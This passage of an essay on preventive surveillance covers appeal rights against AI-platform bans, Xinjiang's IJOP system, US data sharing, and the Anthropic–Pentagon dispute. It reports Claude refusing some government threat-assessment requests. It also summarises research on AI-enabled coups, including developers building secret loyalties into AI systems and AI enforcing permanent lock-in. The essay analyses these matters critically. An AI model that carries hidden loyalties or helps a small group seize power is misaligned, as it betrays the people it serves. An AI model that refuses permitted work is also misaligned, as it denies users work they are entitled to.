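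The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR has hardly any detail, which makes it a standard in Kaminski and Urban's sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a computer-generated explanation alone doesn't satisfy this right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the related right to information, in a case about a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency had to give her an intelligible explanation of how it had used her data. If it claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could have.

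Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day, so software presumably decided most of them alone. But Article 22 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A freelance programmer who loses their main tool might qualify, while someone who used Claude for recipes probably wouldn't.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, which can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but whose decision doesn't bind the platform. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself among the services it covers, but says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic applies the DSA only to certain features of Claude.ai, so a user banned over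 a private conversation with Claude might have no right to take the case to an outside body.

American users have much less to rely on. The constitutional right to due process that helped Latif binds the government, not private companies.

A user whom a company has reported to the police is worse off than one it has only banned, wherever they live. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a way to appeal against a referral, and the user may first learn of it when an officer comes to the door, as the woman in Florida apparently did. In Europe, the DSA requires some online services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but does not give the suspect a right to be told. The user could ask under the GDPR who received their data, but national law may allow the company to withhold the answer during an investigation.

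Under the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases someone's data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the police received the data, they then decide under their own rules whether to delete their copy. A company could go further and attach a case number to every referral, so that it could send a correction as soon as an appeal succeeded. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the police had received data from any of the 42,000 accounts it restored or, if they had, whether Anthropic told them about the mistake.

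## What happens when preventive control grows without checks?

Unlike the travellers on America's No Fly List, people whom the police flagged in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, could not take their government to court. The authorities there monitored everyone and answered to nobody outside the ruling Communist Party. They said they were fighting terrorism, and there had been attacks, but by credible estimates they held as many as a million people in camps.

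### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that combines data about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, examines the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP. The group obtained a copy of the app in 2018 and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. The researchers couldn't log in or see the central system, so the report shows what officials had to record and investigate, but not everything the police did with the data.

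Officials entered personal details into the system, including height, blood type, religious and political status, and car colour. The system also drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and electricity meters, and on the locations of phones, vehicles and identity cards. In a separate programme, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65.

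The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had some connection to violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Others had returned from abroad, used an abnormal amount of electricity, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone or seldom used their front door. Officials also had to check phones for 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. Much of this seems to have worked through simple rules. For example, officials had to investigate anyone who drove a car registered to another person. The police needed data about everybody and enough staff to follow up, but they didn't need advanced AI.

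One of the China Cables, Chinese government documents leaked in 2019, covers a single week in June 2017, when the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. That was about one in 400 of the region's roughly 10 million people. According to ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published the documents, the authorities sent 15,683 of those flagged to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds lost their freedom. The week may not have been typical, but at that pace the camps would have taken in about 815,000 people in a year.

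Nobody can calculate the system's precision, because no independent court tested the accusations, but a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives some idea of it. Only about one in ten cases on the list mentions terrorism or extremism, and Chinese law defines both so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can count. One woman on the list had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

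The Chinese government says that it targets terrorists precisely. In 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 of them since 2014 and to have prevented any attack for more than two years. The danger was real, since a bombing at a market in Urumqi killed dozens of people in 2014. The monitoring may have stopped some attacks, but outsiders can't verify this. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that the government had to lock people up for having WhatsApp to prevent them.

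Hardly any of the conditions for auditing or contesting a system were present:

| Condition | Situation in Xinjiang |
|---|---|
| Clear rules | Residents had to guess which apps and files were forbidden |
| Record of what officials did | Detailed, but for their superiors |
| Independent auditor | None: the police ministry answers only to the party |
| Published totals | The figures for flags and camp detentions come from leaks |
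| Consequences for breaches | Officials risked punishment for being too lenient |
| Notice and reasons | Officials didn't have to say why they wanted the data or how they would use it |
| Independent appeal | No right to a lawyer and no effective remedy |

The app kept a thorough record of police work, logging officers' locations and scoring their performance. But with no independent auditor, superiors could use that record to make officers stricter. Evidence didn't necessarily help the people flagged, either. When police found WhatsApp on one man's phone, he explained that it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad, and they asked for a receipt. His wife, Inzhu, told Human Rights Watch that she sent one and that the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

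### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Xinjiang is an extreme case, but some of the pressures that made its system grow also exist in democracies. One is function creep. The IJOP was meant to prevent attacks such as bombings, but the 36 types of people it flagged included those who had more children than the law allowed.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using an app called Mobile Fortify in 2025. Agents point a phone at a stranger, and the software compares the face with government photographs, including those that officers take of travellers at the border. According to an official document obtained by 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app, people can't refuse a scan and the government keeps the picture for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said that officers had used the app more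 than 100,000 times.

404 Media also reported in 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched a network of more than 83,000 licence-plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Whatever the reason, the search went beyond finding stolen cars, which is why towns usually buy these cameras. In January 2026, 404 Media described a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE. The tool maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct. Some of its data comes from the federal health department.

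American courts can sometimes stop agencies from sharing personal data unlawfully. ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS gave it about 47,000 of them. In November a federal judge ruled that the sharing was unlawful and blocked it, but ICE already had those addresses.

### Watching gets cheaper, and fewer people can refuse

When surveillance is expensive, governments have to choose whom to watch. In 2014 Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect covertly by car cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour. AI could similarly lower the cost of reading people's messages. Suppose software can read a million words for 10 cents (an invented price). If somebody sends and receives 10,000 words a day, reading all of them would cost about 37 cents a year. A person reading 250 words a minute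 would need more than 240 hours to read the same messages.

Surveillance in Xinjiang still depended heavily on human labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and question residents, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the system's demands. Human Rights Watch expected automation to take over some of this work.

Automation would also remove people who might refuse an order. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces held back. A month later, Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate without permission. He couldn't have made that choice if software had controlled the gate. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county in Xinjiang, made a similar choice when he released more than 7,000 people from the internment camps. According to internal documents that the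 *New York Times* published in 2019, the Communist Party removed him from power and prosecuted him.

### Officials pay for missed attacks and not for false alarms

Wang's punishment also illustrates a problem with incentives. An official may go to prison for releasing somebody who later plants a bomb, but usually loses nothing for detaining an innocent person. If missing an attacker would be 1,000 times as bad for the official as detaining somebody by mistake, a self-interested official would detain anyone whose chance of attacking seemed higher than 1 in 1,001. If false alarms had no consequences for the official, he or she would detain anyone who seemed to have any chance of attacking, however small.

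American banks have a milder version of this incentive, which is why they file millions of reports of suspicious activity. A democracy can weaken the incentive by giving false alarms greater consequences, for example by making an agency pay compensation for them from its own budget. If missing an attacker were only ten times as bad for the official as a false alarm, the threshold for acting against someone would rise to a 1 in 11 chance that the person is an attacker.

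### Silence looks like success

People who know they are being watched also say less, as the studies of Wikipedia and Google searches suggested. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. If everyone hides their opposition, each opponent feels alone, and officials can cite the silence as proof that the system works.

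Self-censorship misleads rulers too, because they can't tell loyalty from fear. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the governments that fell. Self-censorship may therefore keep a regime in power for decades and then make it collapse very quickly.

### Does surveillance keep autocrats in power?

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest.

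It was harder to tell whether these purchases reduced protest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. So Beraja and his colleagues used the weather, which affects how many people go out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police buy. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had less effect in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies also produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract. The findings suggest a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy more surveillance, the contracts help companies improve it, and the improved surveillance reduces unrest.

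Preventive control doesn't stop all protest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions despite surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although police also tracked down some demonstrators. Fewer protests don't prove that people support the government, and the unrest data comes from news reports, which can miss small or censored events.

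### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI to a government can also refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but continued to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

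In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the term "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, says he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

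The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Commanders also couldn't be sure that Claude would work when they needed it, because it had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

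Anthropic replied that the law hasn't kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. This could amount to mass monitoring and still be lawful. If the Department had no such plans, Anthropic's surveillance clause would have restricted it little, but the clause would also have left a company to interpret the word "surveillance" during an operation.

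OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February. It accepted "all lawful purposes", with three stated limits, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, where the company can use its own classifiers to check that the Department respects the limits. (xAI had reportedly accepted the Department's standard a few days earlier.)

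Critics thought the agreement left too much room for surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI said it had added language ruling out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that nobody had formally signed the change. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered". The new wording covers intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the Department collects incidentally while watching foreigners. Incidental collection is how Americans' messages end up in the Section 702 database.

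The government went well beyond choosing another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
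|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, aimed at sabotage by adversaries | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers "any person" able to disrupt a system |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |
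| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond | No violation of the Constitution |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found signs that the security concern wasn't genuine. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The government also conceded that no statute authorized the order against contractors. But National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out that Lin left the government free to choose its AI supplier.

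In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the statute too broadly. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies won't adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds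 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By late November the court had apparently not decided, so Anthropic was still excluded from the Department's supply chain.

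The dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak check on surveillance. The Department had another supplier within two days, and the next company will know the possible consequences of refusing. It is also an odd check for a democracy to rely on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. I think he has a point, because nobody elected Anthropic and it could change its terms at any time. But his argument depends on the law already forbidding the worst uses. If it is legal to analyse bought data about the whole population, Congress would have to prohibit it.

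### Could AI make tyranny permanent?

Unchecked surveillance could lead to lock-in, meaning a political order that can prevent its own replacement for a very long time. This would be worse than what most people who worry about such surveillance expect, which is a bad government that eventually falls.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian rule could become permanent in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He noted that twentieth-century totalitarian regimes didn't usually fall to popular uprisings. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died because their successors believed in the system less. Free countries abroad also made the regimes look bad by comparison. A lasting tyranny would therefore have to solve the problem of succession and get rid of foreign alternatives. Caplan thought that better surveillance, longer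 lives for leaders and loyalty screening could help with succession, and that a world government would remove the alternatives.

Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are guesses, as he admits, but the gap between them shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether people have another country to go to. It also makes Bostrom's recommendation of stronger global governance look riskier, although a treaty on dangerous laboratories would be far more limited than a single world state.

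Caplan wrote before AI officials seemed a serious possibility. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could solve the succession problem completely. A regime could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and use them to correct any errors. AI systems that shared those goals could run the police, the army and the economy. They wouldn't grow old or abandon the regime's goals, and if no rival could defeat them, the regime could in principle last as long as its infrastructure did.

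Before preventive control can go that far, somebody has to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make this easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. People planning a coup have historically needed many others to cooperate, and these uses of AI would reduce that need.

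There are good objections to this argument. It assumes that a ruler can make AI systems reliably loyal, but researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that these systems will follow anyone's instructions. A dictator who gets this wrong might lose power to them. The people who share control at the top could also turn on each other. And a regime that plans for a thousand years has to survive disasters and inventions that nobody can predict, which rigid goals might make harder.

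The historical record is mixed on how long severe repression can last. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years and was at its most repressive for only part of that time. But North Korea has survived since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice, without advanced AI. I find it plausible that AI would help a regime like that last longer. The idea that it could last for millennia is much more speculative, and depends mostly on whether one regime could dominate all the others.

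### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

A monitoring system can reduce the risk of catastrophe and increase the risk of lasting tyranny at the same time. It does more good than harm if

ΔC × L_C > E + ΔT × L_T

Here ΔC is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and L_C is how bad that catastrophe would be. E is the everyday harms, such as lost privacy, self-censorship and wrongful arrests. ΔT is the increase in the probability of lasting tyranny, and L_T is how bad that tyranny would be.

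The numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a lasting tyranny 80. Without checks, a system of preventive control would prevent half of all catastrophes over the next century, and its everyday harms would total 0.2 units.

The tyranny term needs three estimates. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that a government wanting to make itself permanent gains control of the system, a 50 per cent chance that it can then use the system to crush its opponents, and a 20 per cent chance that the result lasts. Multiplying these gives a 1.5 per cent added risk of lasting tyranny, which is an expected loss of 1.2 units.

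Now suppose the system has checks: several independent bodies hold the keys, the software can search only for a few narrowly defined threats, and courts and journalists can find out about abuse in time to stop it. A would-be tyrant is just as likely to gain control, but the chance that the system can be turned on opponents falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and the chance that they react too late falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The added risk falls to 0.3 per cent, an expected loss of 0.24 units. Everyday harm falls to 0.1 units because there are fewer wrongful arrests.

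The checks may also weaken detection. Approvals take time, deleted data can't be searched again, and attackers can learn from published rules. So suppose the checked system prevents only 40 per cent of catastrophes.

| Risk of catastrophe without monitoring | Net benefit, no checks | Net benefit, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −1.30 | −0.26 |
| 2% | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| 10% | +3.60 | +3.66 |
| 20% | +8.60 | +7.66 |

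With these numbers, the unchecked system is worth having only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2.8 per cent, and the checked one only if it is above 0.85 per cent. Above about 10.6 per cent, the unchecked system is better than the checked one, because the extra catastrophes it prevents outweigh the tyranny it makes possible. Someone who believes the risk is that high can therefore argue consistently against checks that slow detection.

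That argument holds only if the checks make detection worse, and they may not. Auditors can find rules that flag thousands of people without good reason, and dropping those rules frees investigators for real cases. People may also be more willing to report a dangerous neighbour to police they trust. If the system with checks also prevented half of all catastrophes, it would be better at every level of risk.

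The losses are even harder to estimate than the probabilities. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put L_T above L_C. But if extinction is so bad because it prevents all future lives, L_C could be far larger. L_C also depends on the catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas a locked-in tyranny by definition rules out recovery.

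Catastrophe and tyranny can also make each other more likely. After a terrible attack, a frightened public may accept almost any government powers, so preventing the attack can protect liberty as well as lives. But a tyranny can cause catastrophes through war or famine, and a government that punishes people for reporting bad news is less likely to hear about a leaking laboratory.

Governments can also remove checks, as President Trump did when he dismissed most of the board that had reviewed the NSA's phone records program. A safeguard that a new government can quickly abolish should hardly lower the estimated risk of tyranny, because it would disappear in the situation it was meant for. A safeguard should lower the estimate more if removing it requires several independent bodies to agree, or if the system never collected the data.

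Finally, the case for dropping the checks depends on a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The officials who want the powers will often make that estimate themselves, using evidence they say they can't publish. They may be right, but they have the same incentive to overestimate risk that leads officials to detain too many people. An independent body with access to the evidence should therefore review the estimate before anyone relies on it.
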